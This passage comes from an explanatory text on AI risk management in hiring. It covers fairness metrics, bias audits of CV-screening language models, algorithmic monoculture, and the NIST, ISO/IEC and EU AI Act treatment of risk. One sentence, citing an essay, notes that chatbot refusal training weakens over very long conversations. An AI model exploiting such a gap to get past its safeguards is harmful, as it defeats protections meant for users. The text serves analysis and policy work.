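For group A this gives 0.8 × 4 × 1/9 = 35.6%, and for group B, 0.8 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 13.3%. The two calculations differ only in the middle term, which depends only on the base rate. So if *t* and *v* are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, *f* must also differ, unless the tool never passes an unsuitable applicant or never passes a suitable one.

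The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar one in 2016 for scores rather than pass-or-fail decisions. If a score is calibrated, then in each group, for example, 70% of the people who score 70 are suitable. The average score will then differ between the groups for suitable people, unsuitable people or both, unless the groups have the same proportion of suitable people or the predictions are perfect.

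Both papers followed a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's developer replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

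Pass rates also conflict with the other metrics, and making the tool more accurate does not reduce this conflict. A group's pass rate is *tp*/*v*, so if *t* and *v* are equal across groups, the ratio of the pass rates is the ratio of the base rates, which here is 60 to 80, or 0.75. If the vendor improved the tool until 99% of those passed were suitable, the gap in *f* would shrink from 22 percentage points to 2, but the ratio of the pass rates would stay at 0.75. Even a tool that passed every suitable applicant and nobody else would have this ratio, and so would fail the four-fifths rule.

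The theorem rules out exact equality, which few employers need. If the base rates were 80% and 76%, the same tool would have a pass ratio of 0.95, and the gap in *f* would be about 7 points. Many people could accept that. The conflict becomes serious when the base rates are far apart, which is also when people are most likely to argue about fairness.

### Choosing a metric

Each metric protects different people. A suitable applicant from group B has most reason to want equal opportunity, since it gives her the same chance as a suitable applicant from group A. Recruiters benefit from predictive parity, because without it they would learn to trust a pass from one group more than from the other, and would probably act on it. Demographic parity appeals to people who think good jobs should be shared among groups, or who distrust the employer's idea of suitability. Predictive equality matters to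 unsuitable applicants, even though they have no claim to pass. In group A, 640 of them get a chance to talk their way into a job, and some will succeed and learn on the job. Group B gets fewer of these chances in proportion to its unsuitable applicants.

Choosing a metric means deciding what the employer owes to whom. Calculation cannot settle which of these claims should win, and the frameworks leave that decision to the user. ISO/IEC's technical report lists its metrics without warning that they conflict, though it says that picking the right one is the main challenge and that no system can always satisfy everyone's idea of fairness. NIST's Playbook suggests a general metric "if appropriate", together with custom ones that the organisation develops with affected communities. It also suggests recording the metrics the organisation considered but did not use. This is good practice because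 a vendor that tried five metrics and published only the two it passed would have to list the other three.

Suppose the employer requires the gap between groups to be at most five points. The tool passes with a gap of zero if the employer chooses equal opportunity, but fails with a gap of 22 points if it chooses predictive equality. TS 12791 requires the employer to justify its choice, but it could probably give a credible justification for either metric. The requirement to choose in advance helps more, because the employer must commit to a metric before it knows which one makes the tool look fairer.

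A general standard has a decent reason to leave the choice of fairness metric open. A false alarm in a parole decision keeps someone in prison, while a false alarm in a hiring screen wastes an hour of a recruiter's time, so a single metric for every use would often be the wrong one. A standard for hiring could still recommend a metric and give reasons.

Engineers can also make this moral choice for the whole company without noticing, by picking a technique from a list of treatments. One technique in TS 12791 trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's outputs, and penalises the first model until those predictions are no better than chance. The groups must then be getting the same results overall, so the technique enforces demographic parity.

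Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has forbidden American employers to use different cut-offs for people of different races or sexes. If the groups are defined by race or sex, an American employer therefore can't meet the four-fifths rule by lowering the cut-off for group B until 107 more of its members pass. The ban would probably also cover another technique in TS 12791, using separate models for separate groups. It is legally safer to make a change that applies to every applicant, such as dropping the requirement for unbroken experience.

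### When the records are biased

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows who is suitable. In practice, "suitable" usually means that a manager gave a similar person a good performance rating in the past. Employers also don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they cannot calculate from their own records what share of suitable applicants passed. ISO/IEC describes the same difficulty with parole, where nobody can observe whether prisoners denied parole would have reoffended. It adds that if the police arrest one group too readily, a model trained on arrests will overestimate that group's risk.

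Suppose the managers in the hiring case were biased against group B. In truth, 80% of its applicants are suitable, exactly as in group A, but the managers' standards would count only 60%. Of the 1,200 people from group B whom the records class as unsuitable, 600 would in fact do the job well. If those 600 are spread evenly between the people the tool passed and the people it rejected, the results change as follows:

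| Group B | According to the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 1,440 (80%) | 1,520 (63%) |
| Suitable applicants who are rejected | 360 | 880 |
| Share of those passed who are suitable | 90% | 95% |

The tool seemed to satisfy equal opportunity, but a suitable applicant from group B has a 63% chance of passing, compared with 80% for one from group A. The theorem does not justify this gap, because the true base rates are equal. Only demographic parity gave a useful warning, because it was the only metric that did not depend on the managers' opinions. This is the best argument for keeping something like the four-fifths rule.

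Demographic parity would have given the same warning even if the managers had been right. To find out whether they were, the employer needs evidence that did not come from them. It could give a sample of applicants a work test and have somebody mark it without seeing their names. It could also compare the managers' ratings with something they do not control, such as sales figures or error counts, although these can reflect the biases of customers and clients. The most informative and most expensive method is to hire a few people whom the tool would have rejected and see how they do. TS 12791 asks organisations to consider the unintended effects of labels that stand in for something nobody can observe, but an employer cannot learn the true figure from the standard.

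Even if the records are accurate, it might be that only 60% of group B are suitable because their schools were worse. The tool would be measuring a real difference caused by injustice, and an employer that acted on it would pass that injustice on. Some people think an employer owes applicants only an accurate judgement of what they can do now, while others think it should at least offer training or recruit in places it used to ignore. This disagreement cannot be resolved with a fairness metric, because both sides accept the same numbers.

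### Audits of language models that screen CVs

Auditors can avoid the problem of base rates by comparing otherwise identical applicants. For example, an auditor copies a CV and changes only the name. If the tool treats the two versions differently, a difference in ability can't explain it. TS 12791 recommends a version of this test for generative AI, using prompts that differ only in the information about a person's group.

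Economists developed the method to test human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to companies in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names. In 2022, a much larger study of 108 big American companies by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found that typically black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

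Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment on fourteen language models. They built pairs of applicants with the same education and work history for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs, and gave each applicant a typically black or white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. A second comparison, between men and women, used 48,048 pairs and thirteen models.

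The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of these results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Ten of the twelve newer models in the gender comparison favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable racial or gender gap.

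Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias when training their models, then settled near neutral. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the claim of a reversal between model generations is based on a single model from 2023. The models were mostly small or cheap, and they answered with one word and no reasoning. A vendor that scores 12,000 CVs a year might well choose a cheap model too, but its instructions to the model could change the result in either direction.

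Whether the newer gaps are a problem depends on how one defines fairness. Gao and colleagues say that a screener that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. ISO/IEC's technical report gives almost the same behaviour as an example of a positive effect of bias, in which developers of a hiring system favour one gender to make up for its past under-representation. A deliberate, documented correction is easier to defend than a side effect the employer didn't know about, though in the United States either could count as disparate treatment.

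The gaps are small but not negligible. If 3,000 of the employer's applicants belonged to a group that the tool disfavoured by 2.12 points, about 64 would lose their chance each year because of their names. The four-fifths rule would often miss a gap of this size, because a two-point gap gives a ratio of 0.96 if half of the applicants pass, and of 0.8 if one in ten does. The employer could run a paired test itself, since CVs with swapped names cost almost nothing to produce. Around a thousand pairs would have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, while a gap of half a point would take many thousands.

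The averages also understate how often the model treated paired applicants differently. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total). Its overall gap of 3.01 points implies that it favored the black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, and the model might have been nearly as inconsistent with two white names. An applicant whose chances depend on such inconsistency has still been treated arbitrarily, even if the gains and losses cancel out across her group.

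Gaps can also cancel out between groups. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave black men lower ones. The differences amounted to roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. An auditor who looked only at race could have missed the lower scores for black men, because higher scores for black women would partly offset them. ISO/IEC warns about this and suggests testing combinations of traits as well as each trait alone.

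The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this on six models that anyone can download. Assertive, competitive wording lowered the models' recommendation scores for women, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). Wording that subtly signals exclusion lowered scores for non-white candidates much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. These numbers are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' percentage points. The set-up was also artificial, because the main cause of the effects was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or gender, which few CVs contain. Still, employers can act on the result cheaply by rewriting their advertisements.

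Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday, the vendor Derek Mobley sued, must face class-action claims of discrimination against black applicants, women and older workers. Paired tests would be useful evidence in such a case, but only about the details the auditor changed, such as names or labels. A tool that ignored names could still mark down everyone with a career break, so it could pass a paired test of names but fail the four-fifths rule.

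### Parity as a minimum check

Fairness metrics are useful because nobody would find most of these problems without them. A recruiter who sees one application at a time cannot notice that group B passes three-quarters as often as group A, and a rejected applicant cannot tell that a different name would have got her an interview. Metrics also fit the risk process unusually well because they can give a risk owner a specific finding to investigate, such as a pass ratio that fell below 0.8 in March, rather than a general concern that some applicants may be treated unfairly.

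The case against group metrics is that an organisation may treat equality between groups as the whole of fairness. The employer in the example could satisfy the four-fifths rule by rejecting 400 more people from group A. The pass rates would then be 66.7% for group A and 53.3% for group B, a ratio of exactly 0.8, but nobody in group B would be better off. A tool that scored applicants at random would do well on demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, although applicants could fairly complain that it had ignored their work. NIST's Playbook warns that organisations can oversimplify and game their measurements. It also recommends looking at small groups and individuals, which is good advice but hard to follow with a metric that compares averages.

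Disability shows the limits of comparing groups most clearly. American law treats many disability cases as "screen out", in which a person loses a job opportunity because a disability made them do badly on an assessment. Schwartz and colleagues point out that comparing groups can miss this, and that closing the gap between groups need not prevent it. Suppose 1,000 of the 12,000 applicants have a disability, and the tool rejects 20 of them because illness left long gaps in their CVs. If the other 980 pass at the overall rate of two in three, the pass rate for disabled applicants is 65.3%, against 66.7% overall. The ratio is 0.98, which would satisfy almost any threshold, yet all 20 have lost their chance for a reason that may have nothing to do with how well they would do the job. They need a person to read their applications properly, and the employer may be legally required to provide one.

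## Societal harm

Societal harm is harm to groups, institutions, shared goods or the environment that nobody can see by looking at users one at a time. For example, if most employers in a region use the same hiring tool, the people it misjudges can hardly find work there. An employer can find bias within its own tool by comparing pass rates, and a rejected applicant can complain about her own score, but neither the comparison nor the complaint would reveal that most employers use the same tool.

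### How the frameworks define it

NIST's framework classifies harm by whether it affects people, organisations or ecosystems. Harm to people can affect individuals (their rights, safety or economic opportunities), groups (through discrimination, for example) or society as a whole (by damaging democratic participation or access to education, for example). Harm to organisations includes lost money and reputation. Ecosystems include any system whose parts depend on one another, such as the global financial system, as well as natural resources. NIST also says that risks can be systemic or localised, and long-term or short-term. Exclusion from a regional labour market could be classed as harm to individuals or to an ecosystem, and an assessor who records each lost opportunity separately will miss the pattern across the region.

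The Generative AI Profile is more specific, and three of its twelve risk areas mainly concern society: environmental impacts, such as the electricity that models use; information integrity, which suffers when false content spreads so widely that people stop trusting reliable sources; and harmful bias and homogenisation, the latter meaning that outputs or decisions become too alike. The profile also describes risks at the "ecosystem level", beyond any single system or organisation, such as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. This is the applicant's problem, but the profile's suggested actions are for individual organisations.

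ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report from 2022, surveys ethical and societal concerns. In *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, Sankaran (2025) lists fairness, transparency and respect for human values among the report's principles. The report also covers labour practices, community involvement and environmental sustainability, none of which is among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. ISO/IEC states that the report does not advocate any particular set of values, so an employer could use it to identify harms it had overlooked, but not to decide which matter most. Sankaran also warns that voluntary ISO standards have little force where the law does not back them.

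ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to carry out an impact assessment, which studies a system's effects on people and society. ISO/IEC 42001 requires one alongside the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. The organisation decides when to assess a system, who does the work and who approves the result. It also sets thresholds for sensitive uses, which need closer scrutiny, and restricted uses, which it limits or forbids. The assessors then describe the system, its data, its model and where it will run. They list everyone the system could affect and record the likely benefits and harms for each, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse. They repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes.

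In the hiring case, the employer would have to consider people who never applied, such as those who gave up after hearing that a machine reads the CVs. This improves on a register that begins with complaints. But each assessment covers only one system and its foreseeable uses, and the employer may not know which tool its competitors use.

The EU's main term, "systemic risk", is narrower. The AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on those models. These effects include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells developers who sign it how to meet their duties. They must always assess four risks and look for others. The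 four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A hiring monoculture probably falls outside this definition. It arises when many employers use the same model, even a crude one, so it isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The code also applies only to the model's developer. The vendor and the employer have other duties under the Act, but neither has to assess an applicant's combined outcomes across several employers.

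### Why a company's register misses it

Small effects add up across many users. Suppose each of the employer's 12,000 yearly applicants spends half an hour rewriting a CV to suit the tool. Nobody would complain about half an hour, but most of the effort is wasted, because applicants gain little advantage over one another when they all do it. The total is 6,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. Across a thousand such employers it would be 3,000 jobs, yet no single employer has a reason to list it as a risk.

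Societal harm also tends to have many causes. If fewer disabled people find work in a region, the screening tools may be responsible, but so may a recession or the closure of a bus route. An assessor who has to rate the likelihood and severity of "our tool lowers disabled employment" can't separate these causes using the employer's own data.

Some societal harm takes years to appear. If a hiring tool favours experienced applicants, employers may hire fewer beginners, and the industry may run short of skilled staff ten years later. Checking a sample of CVs every few months would never reveal this shortage, and the employer may have replaced the tool twice by then.

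Finally, a register needs an owner for each risk, and nobody on the staff can take charge of the regional labour market the way the head of recruitment can take charge of unanswered complaints. Company-wide risk management makes this worse because it tends to describe every risk as a loss to the company. In October 2026, NIST published draft guidance on technology risk that recommends describing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. This is sensible for budgeting, but it means that societal harm counts only as far as it threatens the company's finances, mission or reputation.

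### Five employers and one tool

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five employers use the same tool and it makes the same errors for each, the chance is 20%.

| Suitable applicants | Independent errors | One shared tool |
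|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Rejected by none of the five | 2,949 | 7,200 |
| Rejected by some but not all | 6,048 | 0 |
| Rejected by all five | 3 | 1,800 |

In both cases, every employer's register shows that the tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, about 1,800 a year, for a total of 9,000 wrongful rejections across the five employers. Even a regulator who added up all five registers could not tell whether 3 people or 1,800 were rejected by all five employers. She would need to track individual applicants from one employer to the next.

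The shared tool also has an advantage, because 7,200 people are never wrongly rejected, compared with 2,949 when the errors are independent. Whether that makes up for the 1,800 people rejected everywhere depends on how much worse that is than being rejected once. For someone who needs one job, a fifth rejection is much more harmful than a first one that is followed by an offer from another employer.

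Real tools will usually fall between the two extremes, but even a small overlap in their errors can greatly increase the number of people rejected everywhere. Suppose five different tools all wrongly reject applicants with an unusual career path, who make up 5% of suitable applicants. The tools' other errors are independent, and each tool still rejects 20% of suitable applicants overall. About 450 people are then rejected by all five tools, 150 times as many as if all the errors were independent, even though three-quarters of each tool's errors are.

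### How alike the errors are

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed and tested the idea that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, tend to fail the same people. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to the task. A vendor's own rules and adjustments might therefore make its tool err differently from others built on the same language model, but the employer can't assume they will.

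Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models answer multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may therefore wrongly reject fewer people but become more likely to reject the same people. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to hiring, because a screening tool has only one way to reject someone and the figure excludes cases where only one model was wrong. Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring test, and its results matched theoretical predictions about monoculture. *Monocultural Biases* (2026)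 adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

The best data on real applicants come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients ask applicants to play online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to favour people who played like the client's current employees. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect a person's later applications for most of a year.

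On average the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no human considered them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down for all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were turned down for all ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found that more people were turned down for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

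These correlated rejections may not be correlated errors, though. Someone unsuited to one job in finance is probably unsuited to the next, and careful human recruiters working separately would also reject some people repeatedly. The study did not measure whether the games predict good work, so it cannot show how many of the 4% were wrongly rejected.

The comparison with other employers doesn't settle whether a single vendor causes the extra repetition. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 made-up applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to big American companies, and found that the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. They took this as a sign that it does. But Kline and colleagues had designed their CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary much more, and that variation is the main reason separate recruiters would agree.

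A simulation in the same study suggests that exclusion was less complete than in the five-employer example. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the vendor's models assess 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But applicants can't apply everywhere, and when the simulation limited them to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

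The vendor's data show that combining employers can also hide a problem. Across all positions, black applicants passed 90% as often as white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions had an adverse impact on black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications.

### Does a shared tool leave more people jobless?

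*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the concern about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. A company that loses its first choice to a competitor hires its second, so an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another, even when both use the same ranking.

They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same random ranking, candidate C stays jobless in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm uses its own random ranking, C stays jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also a one-in-three chance. The five-employer example counts who passes a screen, not who gets hired, which is the only reason it seems to contradict this. If the five employers have 500 vacancies in total, they will normally hire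 500 people whichever tools they use.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who then doesn't get the job. They concede that an interview can give a candidate practice and confidence. A shared tool may also make discrimination easier to find, because investigators can examine one ranking instead of the interplay of many. They think the better objection to a shared tool is about information, because several different algorithms can catch good candidates whom a single one would miss. An employer could combine them into one larger system, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

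Hedden and Raghavan's argument works against the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but less well against the claim that it concentrates unemployment on the same people. With separate tools, as they note, who gets a job depends partly on which employers happen to hire first. The order makes no difference under one fixed ranking, so the same people can lose in every round until the tool changes. Long unemployment drains savings, damages health and drives some people out of work for good. Five people who each miss a year of work are probably better off than one person who misses five, so the 1,800 still matter even if the unemployment rate doesn't change.

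### Who decides which harms count

People often complain when they are harmed individually, but societal harms mostly enter a company's risk process because somebody put them on a list. Whoever writes that list therefore has a good deal of power over which ones the company considers.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Under the plan, the Department of Commerce was to revise NIST's framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). NIST describes the revision as a task it was given, while the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says only that the plan "encourages" it. The difference hardly matters in practice, since NIST is part of the Commerce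 Department.

The administration's stated reasons are free speech and accuracy. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the administration holds that AI used in education, work and the media should reflect objective truth rather than ideological agendas. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summary, a related executive order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology that distorts facts about race and sex. The free-speech argument is clearest for misinformation, because if a government framework lists it as a harm, companies have to decide what is false and may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. It is less clear how the argument applies to climate change. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump AI Action Plan* describes the instruction as part of a government-wide effort to end policies and programmes on misinformation, DEI and climate change.

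Critics reply that at least some of these harms are facts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, objected to removing the references to DEI on the grounds that AI bias is proven. FAS is right that bias can be measured. A pass ratio of 0.75 is the same regardless of the politics of the person who calculates it. Whether that ratio is a harm that the employer should reduce is a value judgement, and the administration and its critics disagree about it.

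The effect will depend on how broadly NIST interprets "references". One clear target is a category in the framework's Core that gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. NIST could delete that category without changing its advice on testing for bias. It could also extend the edits to the Generative AI Profile, which has full entries on information integrity and environmental impacts. The instruction mentions only the framework, so it is unclear whether it covers the profile.

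The 2023 text wasn't neutral either. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, but someone still had to choose which harms to include. The White House received over 10,000 public comments before it published the Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee. Neither process gave any special say to the people who would bear the harms. NIST's framework is voluntary, and removing a word from it doesn't forbid companies from considering that harm. A company that doesn't want its list of harms to change with each election can therefore take one from ISO/IEC TR 24368 or write its own. But a team with a deadline will probably look only for the harms on the list it is given.

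More than sixteen months after the plan, NIST still says the framework is being revised, and the 2023 text remains in use with the references intact.

### Fewer hazards, same harm

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that companies often can't reduce societal harms by working separately. The essay says current frameworks let each company look for hazards in the component it builds or uses, on the assumption that fewer hazards will add up to less harm. But harm often comes from the way components, people and institutions interact.

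The essay's main case study is image-based sexual abuse that AI makes worse, but a simpler example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. The essay argues that run-down public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, so better levees alone remove only part of the danger. It makes a similar point about chatbots. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, but this training becomes less effective in the very long conversations people have with them. The essay recommends starting from a harm and tracing everything that contributes to it, instead of starting from a model and guessing what harm it might cause.

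Suppose the five employers begin with separate tools that make independent errors and wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. Each then switches to the same better tool, which wrongly rejects the same 10% at every employer. The error rate in each employer's register halves, and total wrongful rejections fall from 9,000 to 4,500. Yet the number of suitable applicants rejected by all five rises from 3 to 900, even though each employer made a reasonable decision and could prove it to an auditor.

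Companies can fairly reply that they can't manage what they don't control. The employer doesn't choose its competitors' tools, and competitors who agreed on which tools to buy might break competition law. Some scholars cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also defend leaving risk management to developers and deployers, because governments lack the expertise and resources to do it. The essay accepts that companies' expertise is necessary but says it isn't enough, because companies lack independence and their routines can filter out the information that regulators want them to find.

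The essay concedes part of the companies' point in its recommendations. It recommends that deployers assess the risks of their particular uses, not systemic risks, and that governments map how a harm comes about, bring in outside experts and pay for shared infrastructure. It cites the fight against child sexual abuse images, where institutions contribute different expertise and share the costs. Almost everyone agrees on what the harm is in that case, an advantage that work on hiring lacks.

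Control is also a matter of degree. The employer can't see what happens to its rejected applicants elsewhere, but it can ask the vendor how many other local employers use the same model with the same settings. A vendor that recognises the same applicant across clients, as pymetrics could, can also count the people whom every client's tool rejects and have someone read a sample of their CVs. It has little commercial reason to volunteer that count, since the result might frighten its customers, and none of the frameworks specifically requires it.

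## Mitigation, risk tolerance and trade-offs

An employer that has listed and scored its risks can avoid, reduce, share or accept each of them. NIST uses "mitigate" and "transfer" for what others call "reduce" and "share". A single risk often requires several of these options.

### Two risks and four options

Suppose two entries in the employer's register need attention. One concerns unfairness. Of the 12,000 people who apply each year, 600 have a career break, and the tool deducts points for the gap. Staff remove the gap from these CVs, keeping total experience the same, and score them again. Ninety applicants rise from below the cut-off of 60 to above it, so the gap alone keeps 90 people a year from getting an interview. The other entry concerns opacity and covers the 350 rejected applicants a year who ask for a reason and get no useful answer.

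| Option | Career breaks | Missing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Recruiters read all 600 CVs and ignore the scores | The employer switches to a points system that anyone can check |
| Reduce | The vendor removes the deduction for gaps | The vendor supplies the main reasons for each score |
| Share | The vendor pays if applicants win a claim | An insurer covers the cost of disputes |
| Accept | A manager signs for 90 lost interviews a year | A manager signs for 350 unanswered requests a year |

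Sharing a risk works well for bad debts, where the only loss is money, but much less well for ethical risks. If the vendor agrees to pay the employer's legal costs, the employer is safer, but 90 people still lose their interviews. At best, such a contract gives the vendor a reason to fix the tool.

The employer first applies the vendor's fix for career breaks. A second test shows that 24 people still score below 60 because of a career break, since the language model rates such CVs a little lower even without the deduction. This exceeds management's limit of 20 wrongly scored applicants a year from any single cause, so recruiters also read every career-break CV that scores between 50 and 59. They spend ten minutes on each of these 120 CVs, and 15 of the 24 people get interviews as a result. The residual risk is nine lost interviews a year, which a senior manager accepts in writing.

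The opacity entry is more awkward. The vendor supplies reasons, but tests show that one in ten does not match what the tool did. If 420 people ask, 378 get a true reason and 42 a false one. Management had decided to tolerate at most 50 requests a year without a true answer, so the entry passes. Somebody suggests sending reasons to all 10,500 rejected applicants. That would give 9,450 people a true reason, 25 times as many as before, but it would also produce 1,050 false ones, and a false reason can lead someone to take a course she doesn't need. Judged by the number of false reasons, the broader policy would reach 21 times the limit. The employer keeps giving reasons only on request, and the count still leaves out the 10,080 people who never ask.

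### The decision to go ahead

In *Manage*, the chapter of NIST's Playbook on responding to risks, organisations decide whether to proceed with a system before they treat its risks. They weigh the risks against the benefits and judge whether the system achieves its purpose. NIST adds that AI may not be the right solution and that organisations should consider alternatives without AI.

NIST says that an AI system meant to assist or replace people requires a baseline of human performance, which is hard to construct because people and machines do a task differently. To estimate one, the employer could give its recruiters 300 CVs, some with a career gap and some with it edited out, and compare how many of each they reject. Suppose the results suggest that recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 30 people a year for a career break. The treated tool does better, wrongly rejecting nine. Recruiters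 could explain their rejections, though people's stated reasons are not always their real ones.

These two entries give the employer a reasonable case for going ahead with conditions. It will repeat the career-break test after every update, and if the count passes 20, recruiters will go back to reading all 600 CVs. Without such a condition, a residual risk someone accepted in March can double by June while the register still lists nine.

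NIST advises organisations to stop when a system is already causing severe harm, when significant harm is imminent, or when catastrophic risks are present. But each organisation judges for itself whether its risks have reached that point. The hiring case would not meet any of these conditions unless the employer counted the original 90 lost interviews as severe harm.

NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. This is hard to apply because different kinds of harm, such as nine lost interviews and 42 false reasons, cannot be added together. The framework's outcome on residual risk covers only risks to later buyers and end users. A rejected applicant is neither, so an employer that followed the wording closely could document the remaining risks to its recruiters and omit those to the people they reject.

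### ISO/IEC 42001's catalogue of controls

ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls for treating risk, in nine groups that include policies, data and supplier relations. Controls are measures such as keeping event logs, documenting where data came from, or defining what a system is for. The organisation first decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It then checks its choice against the catalogue for omissions, and may add controls of its own. It records the results in a statement of applicability, which must justify both the controls included and those left out. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

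To address the career-break problem, the employer would probably select the controls on impact assessment, monitoring and the division of duties with suppliers. It would have to add its own rule that recruiters read applications that narrowly miss the cut-off, because the catalogue has no control that specific.

The standard requires criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it lets the organisation set them. An auditor can therefore object if the employer promised to repeat the career-break test and didn't. If management had set the limit at 100 lost interviews instead of 20 and documented why, the auditor would have much less reason to object, and the original tool would have passed without any risk treatment.

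### What Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to run a risk-management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures in a prescribed order of preference:

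1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add safeguards against whatever it cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Under NIST's framework, the vendor could leave the deduction for gaps in place and mention it in the manual. Article 9 makes that difficult, since removing the deduction is clearly feasible. Insurance doesn't help the vendor comply, because it doesn't protect anyone's health, safety or rights. The vendor must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

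Even so, the law sets no threshold for how much unfairness is too much. The article requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it. In practice the vendor decides first and an authority may disagree later, whereas under a voluntary framework nobody outside the company can effectively challenge the decision.

The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information, so it does not cover the employer's decision to interview nobody below 60. None of this applies to hiring tools before 2 December 2027.

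### The American bank regulator's framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers banks' use of AI, which the OCC now calls super intelligence, in activities such as lending and fraud detection. It is mainly about generative systems and agents. The framework groups sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit, under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

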